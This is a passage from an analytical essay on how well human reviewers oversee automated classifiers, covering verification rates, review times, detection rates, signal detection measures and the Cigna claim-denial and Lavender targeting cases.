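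Five people can't show how common each kind of failure is. But their answers are better evidence for looking-but-not-seeing than the times alone, and an ordinary log wouldn't include them because they came from questioning. We also can't attribute the problem to the use of students, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments in this field, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

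### Reviewers who did worse than the classifier

The same thing happens when people review a classifier's labels one by one. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, asked members of the public whether two photographs showed the same person. In the second half of the task, a simulated facial recognition system's answer appeared below the question. Both photographs stayed on screen until the participant answered, so the verification rate was 100% by design. Participants took an average of 18 minutes for all 168 pairs, or at most about 6 seconds a pair.

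In the first experiment, 53 participants got 75% of pairs right on their own and 83% with the system's help. The system alone got 82 of the 84 pairs in the second half right, or 97.6%, and the researchers had told participants how accurate it was. An average participant with the system's help got about 14 pairs wrong. At most two of those errors could have come from following the system, so the participant must have overturned about 12 correct answers and would have done far better by always agreeing with it.

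People also failed to correct the system when its errors should have been obvious. In the last experiment, the system made eight errors in 84 pairs. For one group, all eight were on easy pairs, each of which at least 89% of unaided participants had judged correctly. Accuracy on those pairs fell when the system gave the wrong answer, and the group got 83% of all pairs right, compared with the system's 90.5%. The researchers had expected this group to fix the errors and beat the system. A group whose system erred on the hardest pairs also scored 83%.

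When the system's answers were right only 55% of the time, these participants did about as well as they had alone, even if nobody had told them how poor it was, so they weren't following it blindly. They could judge roughly how good the system was but couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) write in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* that in such research, a person with an aid usually performs somewhere between the person alone and the aid alone.

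Professionals aren't necessarily better at the task than people paid £2.50 to do it, though they might take more care. Carragher and Hancock cite a test in which passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better on average than untrained people. Individual officers scored from 57% to 95%. Two officers could therefore open every application and spend the same time on each, yet one could miss many more impostors than the other.

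In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had up to 15 seconds to look for bombs, guns and knives in each X-ray image. A simulated explosives detector put a red frame around anything it classed as a possible explosive. It framed 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. One group of screeners saw all 32 wrong alarms on harmless bags, another saw them all on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third saw 16 of each.

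Screeners missed more knives when some of the frames drew their attention to the wrong place. The gap between groups was about 8 percentage points, and it was probably larger for the images with misleading frames, since these were at most half of the knife images. Response times didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a manager comparing them would have had no reason to suspect that one group was missing more knives.

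One possible explanation is that screeners stop searching once they have dealt with the frame. A screener who examines the framed area, finds no explosive and clears the bag has correctly rejected the alarm but let a knife through. The log would show an inspection followed by an override, as it would for a careful reviewer.

### When errors are rare

Searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays they searched contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

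Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed that the effect occurs because people who seldom find a target give up each search sooner and need more evidence before they report one. Others suggested that people press the "absent" key out of habit, but the effect remains when participants can correct such slips. Trained staff also seem to be affected. When Karla Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms known to show cancer into ordinary clinical reading, readers missed 30% of them.

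A person reviewing a classifier is looking for wrong labels, and a good classifier makes them rare. Suppose Wolfe's figures applied to a reviewer who opens 10,000 items. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the reviewer catches 840 of 1,000 errors. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 1%, the reviewer catches 70 of 100. The upgrade is worth having because only 30 errors get through instead of 160. But the reviewer now catches 70% of the errors instead of 84%, and has to inspect about 143 items to catch each one instead of about 12.

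Giving up sooner can be sensible when errors are rare, as the optimal-checking rule implies. But reviewers who do it out of habit, after opening thousands of correct labels, are not considering how much harm the next error would do. Giving up sooner should shorten review times, whereas demanding more evidence before overriding a label might not affect the verification rate or the review time.

Errors can be much rarer in the group that matters most than the overall error rate suggests. Suppose an airport classifier flags 50 of 1,000 bags, 45 of them harmless, and clears the other 950, one of which contains a knife. The overall error rate is 4.6%, but a screener who opened every bag would find wrong labels on 45 of the 50 flagged bags and on only one of the 950 cleared bags, where a missed error is most dangerous.

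### Consulting the aid and inspecting the item

Kunar's own experiments used computer marks, which are boxes that software draws around suspicious areas of a mammogram. In the first experiment, 19 students each looked at 1,000 images per session over two sessions. A tenth of the images contained a cancer. In one session, the marks appeared with the image. In the other, students judged the image alone and could then ask to see it again with any marks, which they did on 34% of trials.

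The 34% is how often the students consulted the aid. It is not a verification rate, because they inspected every image. Students who skipped the aid's marks relied on their own eyes, whereas a reviewer who skips an inspection relies on the classifier. Moderation software that counts any click as an inspection can record consulting an aid as inspecting a post. A moderator who opens a panel explaining why the classifier flagged a post, for example, may not have read the post itself.

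Students missed 32% of cancers when marks were available on request, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically. But they raised fewer false alarms with marks on request, calling 17% of healthy images cancerous instead of 30%. In the second experiment, 20 participants first judged each image without marks, then always saw it again with any marks it had. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% with automatic marks, and false alarms did not differ significantly.

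The second look took an average of 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first. Kunar concludes that participants weren't searching the image again. More likely, they assumed that a mark indicated something they had missed.

That assumption could produce a right answer for the wrong reason. Showing the marks second helped most on images where the mark was in one place and the cancer in another. Participants pressed a key for "present" or "absent" without pointing to anything, so someone who mistook the marked healthy tissue for a cancer would have counted as finding the real one. Kunar acknowledges the problem and suggests having people click on the location, as the airport screeners had to. A moderation team could similarly ask reviewers to highlight the words that justify an override.

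### Measuring what reviewers catch

A missed cancer may be discovered only at a later scan or when the patient falls ill, so an organisation that wants a detection rate sooner has to seed errors. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, software that inserts recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. Huegli and colleagues report that this, together with covert tests, raises the share of bags with a prohibited item to about 2–4%. To test how well screeners oversee a classifier, an airport would need to insert some of these images into bags that the classifier had cleared. To measure the verification rate and the detection rate together, it would have to let screeners decide whether to open those bags, because requiring them to open every seeded bag would hide the errors they miss by not looking.

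The override rate is easier to obtain, and it is useful when the classifier's error rate is known. A reviewer who overrides 1% of labels when 5% are wrong can't have caught more than a fifth of the errors. A reviewer who overrides 15% when 5% are wrong must have changed at least 10% of labels from right to wrong. In the face-matching experiment, the system was wrong about 2.4% of pairs and participants overrode it on at least 14%, so the override rate alone would have been enough to show that they were overriding correct answers. But an override rate that matches the error rate is weak evidence that the reviewer is catching errors, because the overridden labels may have been correct.

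Suppose Sofia and Marcus each oversee 1,000 posts, 100 of them mislabeled. Each opens 500 posts at random, 50 of them mislabeled, and has a median review response time of 20 seconds. Sofia knows the slang of the forums the posts come from, and Marcus doesn't.

| | Sofia | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Verification rate | 50% | 50% |
| Median review response time | 20 s | 20 s |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
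| Wrong labels overridden, of 50 opened | 40 | 15 |
| Correct labels overridden, of 450 opened | 10 | 35 |
| Detection rate, of all 100 errors | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong labels left among the opened posts | 20 | 70 |

The first three rows, which a manager could get from an ordinary log, are the same for Sofia and Marcus. But Sofia cuts the number of wrong labels among the posts she opens from 50 to 20, while Marcus raises the number among his from 50 to 70, so the labels would be more accurate if he accepted them all without looking.

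Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong labels from correct ones from their willingness to override. Let H be the share of opened wrong labels that the reviewer overrides and F the share of opened correct labels that they override. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 overrides wrong labels no more often than correct ones. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards upholding labels.

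Sofia's H of 0.80 and F of 0.022 give a d′ of 2.85 and a c of 0.58. Marcus's H of 0.30 and F of 0.078 give a d′ of 0.90 and a c of 0.97. A hypothetical third reviewer, Lena, overrides 25 of her 50 wrong labels and 1 of her 450 correct ones. Her d′ is 2.84, almost the same as Sofia's, but her c is 1.42. She can tell wrong labels from correct ones about as well as Sofia can, but she wants to be surer before she overrides a label.

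Lena and Marcus both miss many errors, but they need different help. Marcus needs to learn the slang or work on other posts. Lena may only need to hear that her supervisor won't hold an occasional mistaken override against her. Telling them to open more posts or spend longer on each one wouldn't solve either problem.

If a reviewer catches every seeded error, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so analysts adjust such extreme values slightly. F is hard to measure because some of the labels that an organisation takes to be correct will be wrong. A reviewer who overrides one of those deserves credit, so someone else should check the overrides before the analyst counts them as mistakes.

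### What seeded errors can't settle

The simplest way to seed an error is to reverse a label that the classifier got right, but errors made this way tend to be too easy to spot. Face pairs that were difficult for a real recognition system also tended to be difficult for Carragher and Hancock's participants, especially when both photographs showed the same person. A classifier's real errors are therefore likely to be on items that people also find difficult, while a reversed label may be on an item that anyone could judge.

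The detection rate can depend heavily on which errors are seeded. In the last face-matching experiment, unaided people were right about 96% of the time on the pairs that the researchers chose as easy errors, and about 45% of the time on the pairs they chose as hard ones. A company that seeded only easy errors could report a high detection rate and still miss most of its real errors. Reusing the classifier's past mistakes is better, but if the company knows about them only because reviewers caught them, the sample excludes the mistakes that reviewers missed.

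Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeded items. A moderator who sees the same post twice in a month will guess that it is a test, and a knife pasted into an image may have edges that a real one lacks. Reviewers also tell each other about the test items they notice. Once reviewers can spot a test item, the detection rate measures that skill instead of how they treat ordinary work. An organisation can delay this by using each item once per team and drawing items from real traffic.

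Seeding also makes errors more common. If 0.5% of labels are wrong and a manager adds seeded errors at a rate of 2%, reviewers will see about five times as many errors. Given the low-prevalence effect, they will probably catch a larger share of them. This is a benefit if the seeding continues, but if it lasts only for an audit week, the audit will overstate the share of errors reviewers catch during the rest of the year.

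Catching one error may make people more alert to the next. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 2 of the 44 students who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session accepted another at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't. Nearly all of the difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses before the final one, among whom the figures were 0 of 22 and 6 of 22. After 20 correct diagnoses, the figures were 2 of 22 and 3 of 22. The effect may fade as people see more correct diagnoses, but these numbers are too small to be sure.

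Small samples make it hard to assess individual reviewers. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%. To have an 80% chance of telling a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 70%, an analyst would need about 290 seeded errors for each. At four a day, that would take nearly 15 working weeks. Relying on real errors is even slower, because if one label in 1,000 is wrong, someone has to recheck about 60,000 labels to find 60 errors, and that person will miss some too. Pooling a whole team's results gives a reliable figure much sooner, but the average could easily hide a reviewer like Marcus.

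## Inferring trust from checking behaviour

Detection rates take weeks to collect, so managers and researchers often judge a reviewer's attitude by how much the reviewer checks. They usually reason that a reviewer who trusts a classifier expects it to make few errors. That reviewer has less to gain from checking, and so opens fewer items or closes them sooner. A manager who sees few or brief inspections in a log therefore concludes that the reviewer trusts the classifier.

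That conclusion reverses the earlier steps, which show at most that trust leads to less checking. To infer trust from less checking, the manager has to assume that nothing else differs, including the workload, the time and effort a check takes, the stakes, and the reviewer's skill, sense of duty and curiosity.

A moderator's trust in a classifier also may not reflect how many errors they expect from it. They may trust one that gets one label in ten wrong because its mistakes are predictable and easy to undo, yet distrust one that gets one in a thousand wrong because the supplier keeps changing it without notice.

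A low verification rate can still be evidence of trust, but the evidence is weaker when many people who don't trust the classifier would check just as little. For example, consider a team in which 60% of the reviewers trust the classifier. In a quiet week, 80% of those who trust it open fewer than one item in ten, and so do 20% of those who don't. A reviewer picked at random from these light checkers has an 86% chance of trusting the classifier. In a busy week, the shares rise to 95% and 80%, and the chance falls to 64%. Since a reviewer picked at random from the whole team has a 60% chance of trusting the classifier, a low verification rate in the busy week is very weak evidence of trust.

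### Why people with the same beliefs check differently

In the model of optimal checking, trust can lower the error rate a reviewer expects, but it doesn't change how long an error takes to find or how much harm it does. Two reviewers who both believe that 2% of labels are wrong can therefore have very different logs, because errors may take longer to find or do more harm in one reviewer's work than in the other's.

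Workload is the most obvious reason. A moderator with 400 posts to clear in an hour has 9 seconds for each and will accept many labels that they would have checked with more time. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. The interviewees said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their interest in the task, as well as to their confidence in the AI. One said that rushing made them "more mindless", even if the work suffered.

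The effort or delay involved in a check can have the same effect without any time pressure. One moderator can open the thread around a post with a click, while another has to request it from a different team and wait five minutes. The second moderator's log will show fewer checks, which looks like more trust. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar. Ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue spent about an hour each analysing their own images with Claude Science, an AI agent that writes and runs analysis code. One of them wanted to inspect a result in a familiar image viewer and got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Another asked the agent to open the viewer, got nothing, and settled for static plots. A count of viewer uses would have been zero for this second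 biologist, who had wanted to use it.

When the stakes are high, a reviewer may check a label even if they expect it to be right. A moderator may accept the removal of a sunglasses advert without looking at it, but open a removed post by an election candidate the day before the vote, even though they think both labels are equally likely to be right. One of Dissanayake's interviewees made this distinction and said they wouldn't directly use an AI's output for a high-priority task.

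Skill affects how long an error takes to find. The moderator in the earlier example took an average of 10 seconds and had a threshold error rate of 1%. A colleague who barely reads Portuguese might take 40 seconds on Portuguese posts, which would raise the threshold to 4%. If both believe the error rate is 2%, the first moderator checks these posts and the second skips them, even though they trust the classifier equally.

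Some people check because they think it is part of the job. Hugie and colleagues asked the ten biologists to rate how necessary it would be to inspect an AI agent's results at each of ten stages of analysis. The biologists called inspection essential in 75 of the 100 ratings. They said the agent's plain-language explanations increased their trust (an average of 3.9 out of 5), but all ten thought a full explanation and the code were not enough to trust a result they couldn't see. One wrote, "With or without agents the verification always comes down to look at the image." Someone with this attitude might not inspect less often as their trust increases.

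Curiosity can also lead to inspections that have little to do with errors. A moderator may open every post about their own football club. A screener on a slow night shift may open one cleared bag after another to stay awake. Kohn and colleagues mention evidence that operators check more when they have too little to do. That evidence comes from a single conference paper, but if it is right, a quiet shift could produce a log that looks like deep distrust.

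### Checking as a result of trust

Kohn and colleagues place checking within a model of trust in organisations that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. Applied to a classifier, the model starts with how trustworthy the reviewer thinks it is. This depends on its ability and on whether its purpose and principles suit the reviewer, though purpose and principles are harder to apply to software than to a colleague. These perceptions and the reviewer's general tendency to trust produce trust, a willingness to depend on the classifier. The reviewer weighs that willingness against the risk in the situation and acts on it if trust outweighs risk ("risk-taking in relationship" in the model). The outcome changes how trustworthy the classifier seems next time.

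Researchers treat verification as a sign of distrust because a moderator who accepts a label without opening the post takes a risk on the classifier, while opening the post avoids or reduces that risk. But in the model, both choices result from trust and risk together, so a change in risk alone can change whether the moderator checks. Kohn and colleagues also note that people may take a risk as a gamble, without trusting anyone. A moderator who doesn't open a post because an error wouldn't harm them has shown no trust, since trust requires that relying on the classifier could harm them.

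They call inferring trust from behaviour an example of the inverse problem, in which one has to work out which of several causes produced an observed effect. Their main warning is that an operator with a heavy workload may go along with automation for lack of spare attention, which a researcher could easily mistake for strong trust. They recommend also measuring trust with a questionnaire and checking that the answers agree with the behaviour.

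This is good advice, but questionnaires have their own problems. Kohn and colleagues found that people's reported trust doesn't consistently match their behaviour, and that researchers most often measure trust with questions they made up for their own study. They also describe criticism that the most popular published questionnaire produces overly positive answers. So when a questionnaire and a verification rate disagree, either could be wrong.

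The last step of the model creates another difficulty, because checking can also increase trust. One of the biologists suspected that the agent had made a mistake, compared its output with the original image, and concluded, "Sorry, my mistake. It's actually good." Someone who checks often and usually finds correct results has good reason to trust the system. This can hide the effect of trust on checking when researchers compare different people. Suppose Ines checks 70% of items and rates her trust at 4 out of 5, partly because her checks have turned out well, while Paul checks 50% and rates his trust at 2. Either of them would check less if they trusted the classifier more, but in a comparison of the two, the more trusting person checks more.

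### Studies that measured trust and behaviour together

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 people, most of them students and two-thirds of them daily chatbot users, how much they agreed with statements about chatbots. Agreement with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" had a correlation of 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17) with agreement that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it. Pyae concludes that checking is a routine that can go along with trust.

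The result rules out a strong link in this group, but not a weak one. Five participants gave the same answer to all ten statements on the survey's rating scale, which suggests they weren't reading the statements. Someone who answers "strongly agree" throughout counts as both very trusting and a very frequent checker, so such careless answers raise the correlation. When Pyae removed these five participants, the correlation fell to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Single questions also measure attitudes imprecisely, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If only 60% of the variation in each answer reflected real differences between people, a measured correlation of −0.12 would correspond to a true one of −0.20.

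Both answers were also self-reports. People may say they double-check because they feel they ought to, and the survey had no record of what they did. Most participants were frequent users, so the survey may have missed people who stopped using chatbots because they deeply distrust them.

The ten biologists provide a little evidence in the other direction. Sorting cells into types was the stage of analysis, out of ten, where they had the least confidence in the agent. It also tied for the highest stated need for inspection. So confidence may affect where people think they should check, even among people who want to check nearly everything. But these ratings are opinions about what needs inspection rather than records of inspections, and they come from only ten people, nine of whom the researchers had already interviewed about their work.

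Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested an older theory that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In their experiment, 80 students judged from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. A system then advised them with a red cue for "sort out" or a green one for "pass". Each student was randomly assigned a system that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Without a system's advice, students could tell faulty products from sound ones better than the 70% system but not as well as the 90% system.

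Students who trusted the system more after practising with it later followed its green cues more closely (a correlation of 0.31). Trust had no significant correlation with following red cues, and students' confidence in their own unaided judgement was not related to following cues of either colour. The correlation with green cues combines students who had the good system with those who had the poor one. Students trusted the good system more and also followed it more, which could produce a correlation even if trust made no difference among students who had the same system.

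Half of the students in the experiment learned after each decision whether they had been right. This feedback made them follow the system's advice more, but it didn't change how much they said they trusted it. Students with the poor system also followed it to some extent, although they would have done better to ignore it. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people feel they should use an aid they have been given, and should contribute something themselves when the aid is better than they are, but they didn't test this explanation. Their results concern how people respond to advice rather than whether they check it, because the bars stayed on screen until the student decided or 20 seconds had passed.

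A later face-matching experiment had the same limitation, but it shows how trust can affect performance when everyone can see the evidence. In it, 160 people recruited online used a simulated facial recognition system that was right 95% of the time. Before using the system, 130 of them said they trusted it to help and 30 said they didn't. With its help, those who trusted it improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for those who didn't.

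The participants who trusted the system were worse at catching its mistakes, however. Each participant saw two pairs of faces on which the system gave the wrong answer. Those who trusted it got an average of 1.06 of the two right, and those who didn't got 1.33. On similar pairs without the system's answer, both groups got about 1.55 right. The verification rate was 100% in both groups, so it could not have revealed the difference. Nobody had assigned the participants to trust or distrust the system, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

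### Does the rate reflect expectations and the time reflect doubt?

The verification rate and the review response time might reflect different aspects of trust. A reviewer decides whether to open an item before seeing the evidence, so that decision depends on what they expect of the classifier and what they can see in the queue. Once the item is open, they can react to something odd in it. The verification rate might therefore better reflect general expectations about the classifier, while the response time might better reflect doubts about a particular item. This is a hypothesis, and none of the studies described here was designed to test it.

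Some evidence fits the claim about verification rate. In the spacecraft simulation, the students who caught the false diagnosis had checked far more of the evidence than the other students during the nine correct diagnoses before it, which suggests a general habit rather than a reaction to one suspicious case. One of Dissanayake's interviewees described examining an AI system's work at first and then handing the task over once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

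The verification rate also depends on the kind of item. When Pyae asked which outputs people always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. A user who asks for more poems one month will verify a smaller share of the answers, even if they trust the chatbot as much as before. If the queue shows confidence scores, a low score can also make a reviewer doubt a particular item before opening it, which will raise the rate.

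The best evidence on time comes from a laboratory study that Dissanayake and colleagues ran after their interviews. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. After each task, participants rated how thoroughly they had examined the agent's work.

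Participants tended to rate themselves as more thorough on tasks that took them longer than usual (a correlation of 0.26). Generally slower participants did not rate themselves as significantly more thorough than faster ones. We would expect this if a long review is better evidence about the particular task than about the person. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They were also away from the keyboard for a larger share of the time on successful tasks, when they may have been reading or thinking.

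The extra five minutes could easily mislead, because they include the time it took to fix the defect. Someone who had no doubts, noticed the error by luck and then spent five minutes repairing it would produce the same figure. The confidence ratings don't show whether participants had doubts beforehand either, since they gave them at the end of each task, when a person who had found and fixed a defect had good reason to feel sure. Among those who missed the defect, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

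Another comparison in the study bears on whether time also reflects general expectations. Each participant worked on two tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed, which might have lowered their opinion of it. The time they spent on tasks with a hidden defect did not differ significantly depending on whether they had already seen such a failure. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Participants dealt with the hidden defect in 8% of attempts at the hardest task and 75% at the easiest.

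In theory, the two measures can't be separated so neatly, because people who believe the classifier makes fewer errors should both check less often and review faster. It is unclear how much this general expectation still matters once the evidence is on screen. Researchers could test this by giving two groups different figures for the classifier's accuracy and then requiring both to open the same items. If the hypothesis is right, the groups' review times should be nearly the same.

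### How to separate trust from its rivals

The easiest way to improve the inference is to ask reviewers what they believe. Before a session, an analyst could ask, "Of the next 100 posts labelled 'remove', how many labels do you think will be wrong?" The analyst should also ask about posts labelled "keep", because reviewers may expect very different error rates for the two labels. If two reviewers both answer "five" but one opens 60% of the posts and the other opens 10%, their beliefs about the error rate can't explain the difference, and the analyst should look at their workload, skill and instructions.

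The analyst has to ask the question before the session because the reviewer's checks will change the answer. Asking it may make reviewers more careful by reminding them that the classifier errs, so the analyst should ask only a random half of them and compare their behaviour with that of the rest. Kohn and colleagues warn against using estimates of accuracy as the only measure of trust, because such estimates reflect what someone thinks of a system's ability, not their willingness to depend on it. The analyst therefore needs a separate question about trust, preferably one that other researchers have already validated.

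Asking reviewers what they believe can't show that the belief caused their behaviour. To test that, an experimenter can give reviewers the same posts with the same labels, but tell a random half that about 2% of the labels are wrong and the other half that about 10% are. Random assignment should make skilled, dutiful and curious people about equally common in both groups. Wiczorek and Meyer instead randomly varied the system's actual accuracy. This is more realistic, but students with the worse system also saw more bad advice, so it is hard to separate the effect of their expectations from the effect of what they saw.

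At least one of the stated figures will be false, which is acceptable in a laboratory if the researchers explain it afterwards. It is much riskier in a real moderation team, since reviewers who wrongly believe the classifier is excellent may let harmful posts through. An honest alternative is to tell a random half of the team the measured error rate and tell the others nothing. The experimenter then asks both groups what they think the error rate is, to see whether the information changed their beliefs.

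The time each check takes and the workload should be the same for every participant, or the experimenter should randomize them too. Some researchers set a time penalty themselves, as in an experiment Kohn and colleagues mention that imposed 30 seconds for each verification. Participants also need something to lose, such as a bonus for correct verdicts. The invented figures below show what an experiment might find if it varied both workload and stated accuracy.

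| Verification rate | 40 posts an hour | 120 posts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Told that 2% of labels are wrong | 30% | 12% |
| Told that 10% of labels are wrong | 60% | 20% |

Reviewers who expect more errors check more under both workloads, but the difference is 30 percentage points when they have time and only 8 when they are busy. Busy reviewers who expect many errors check less (20%) than unhurried reviewers who expect few (30%). A manager who compared these two groups without knowing their workloads would wrongly conclude that the busy reviewers expect fewer errors.

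The experimenter should also ask about trust after giving the figures and before the review begins. If the figures change how much people check but not how much they trust the classifier, the verification rate is responding to something other than trust, as the students' behaviour did when they received feedback.

A clear difference between groups may be little help in judging one person. Suppose that telling reviewers about more errors raises the average verification rate by 8 percentage points, but rates among reviewers told the same error figure range from 5% to 70%. A manager then can't tell from one reviewer's rate whether they trust the classifier. Comparing each reviewer's rate with their own earlier rate, under the same workload and on similar items, removes much of that variation. A fall from 40% to 15% under those conditions would be a good reason to ask the reviewer whether their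 opinion of the classifier has changed.

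## Reading review records from deployed systems

A manager who sees a reviewer checking less can ask why, but journalists, courts and auditors usually have to rely on whatever records or testimony they can get. In two well-known cases, critics cited the number of seconds spent per decision as proof that human review was meaningless.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the health insurer Cigna denies some claims. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's list allows that pair of codes, the system pays the claim. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. According to internal documents the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022,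 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. PxDx is still an automated classifier, because it sorts claims into those to pay and those to deny.

The article doesn't explain how Cigna timed its doctors. Former employees said doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, so the figure is probably total time divided by the number of denials. If so, it isn't a review response time, because it includes claims that nobody opened.

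At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take only 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which at that speed would have taken about 40 hours, or roughly an hour per working day. Two others denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 in two months. If all the figures cover the same period, these three doctors signed most of the denials, and the average is very weak evidence about any other doctor at Cigna.

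Nobody can read a patient's medical record in 1.2 seconds. If the figure is right, the doctors can't have read the records for more than a small share of the claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna calls the figure inaccurate without giving another, and states that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

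A doctor who knows the policy by heart might confirm in about a second that two codes don't match, but this check adds almost nothing because the software has already established the mismatch. The errors that matter most to patients occur when the medical record justifies a test even though the codes don't. ProPublica describes a man with bone pain whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. A doctor who only compared codes could hardly have found that error, even with more time.

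Cigna also says on its website that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, that it covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, and that patients have already had the treatment before the system checks the claim. These points limit how much harm a wrong denial can do, but they don't show how carefully doctors check the denials. A low number of successful appeals wouldn't prove that the denials were right either. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so most wrong denials might never be discovered.

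The lawsuit began in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the court dismissed the claim for wrongful denial of benefits in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and competed unfairly. Courthouse News reports that the judge found the breach of duty claim adequately pleaded. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't confirm the 1.2-second figure.

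A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one plaintiff, leaving two. Later that month, after Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). It proposes 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and gives 30 November 2027 as the trial date. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The accuracy of the 1.2-second figure remains in dispute until one of the courts examines the evidence.

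### Fifty claims in a minute

One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or 0.2 seconds per claim. The average in the documents is 1.2 seconds per claim, or 60 seconds for a batch of 50, and a doctor could spend that minute in very different ways.

| What the doctor does in 60 seconds | Verification rate | Mean review response time | Time per claim | Detection rate |
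|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens nothing and signs at the end | 0% | – | 1.2 s | 0% |
| Opens one claim for 60 s | 2% | 60 s | 1.2 s | 1.9% |
| Opens five claims for 12 s each | 10% | 12 s | 1.2 s | 4.5% |
| Opens all 50 for 1.2 s each | 100% | 1.2 s | 1.2 s | 5.8% |

The time per claim is the same in every row, so it doesn't show whether a doctor opened almost nothing or opened everything and barely looked. The last column uses the exponential search formula. It assumes that the doctor picks claims at random and would take an average of 20 seconds to find an error in a claim that has one. If the doctor also needs 4 seconds to read a claim before starting to look for errors, the detection rate in the last row falls to zero.

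But the average limits how many errors the doctor can catch. Under the same formula, the detection rate cannot exceed the time per claim divided by the average time it takes to find an error, which here is 1.2 / 20 = 6%. To catch half the errors in a batch at this speed, the doctor would need to find an error in 2.4 seconds or less on average. A company that defends such an average therefore has to argue that its errors are visible almost at once, or that its reviewers know which items to open. Pointing out that some claims got a full minute is not enough.

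### Lavender: about 20 seconds per target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call reported that the Israeli army used an AI-based system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza as targets for assassination (Fortune, 2024). The report relies on testimony from Israeli intelligence officers. One source said they would normally spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the person marked was male (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). Another said that a person had to verify the target for "just a few seconds" (quoted in Common Dreams).

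These times are how long the officers remembered taking to approve a target after turning to it, and don't come from a log. One officer's usual time is not an average for the army, and the two recollections differ, perhaps severalfold.

The army rejects the implication. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) summarises its position as being that the computer's output is only advisory and people still make the key decisions. The army also said in its published reply that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The sources said that officers could adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the raw intelligence behind them. Officers may not have followed the directives, so the army's reply doesn't settle what they did.

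The content of the officers' check is more revealing than its length. +972 reported that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Checking that a target is male catches an error only if the system has marked a woman. A man with no connection to any armed group passes the check whether it takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. The verification rate may be 100% if confirming a target's sex counts as an inspection, but close to zero if an inspection means looking at the intelligence behind the classification.

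### What the law asks of a reviewer

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that policymakers too often check whether a person is present rather than whether that person is able to scrutinise anything. The main legal texts go a little further, but they seldom specify what evidence would prove that scrutiny took place.

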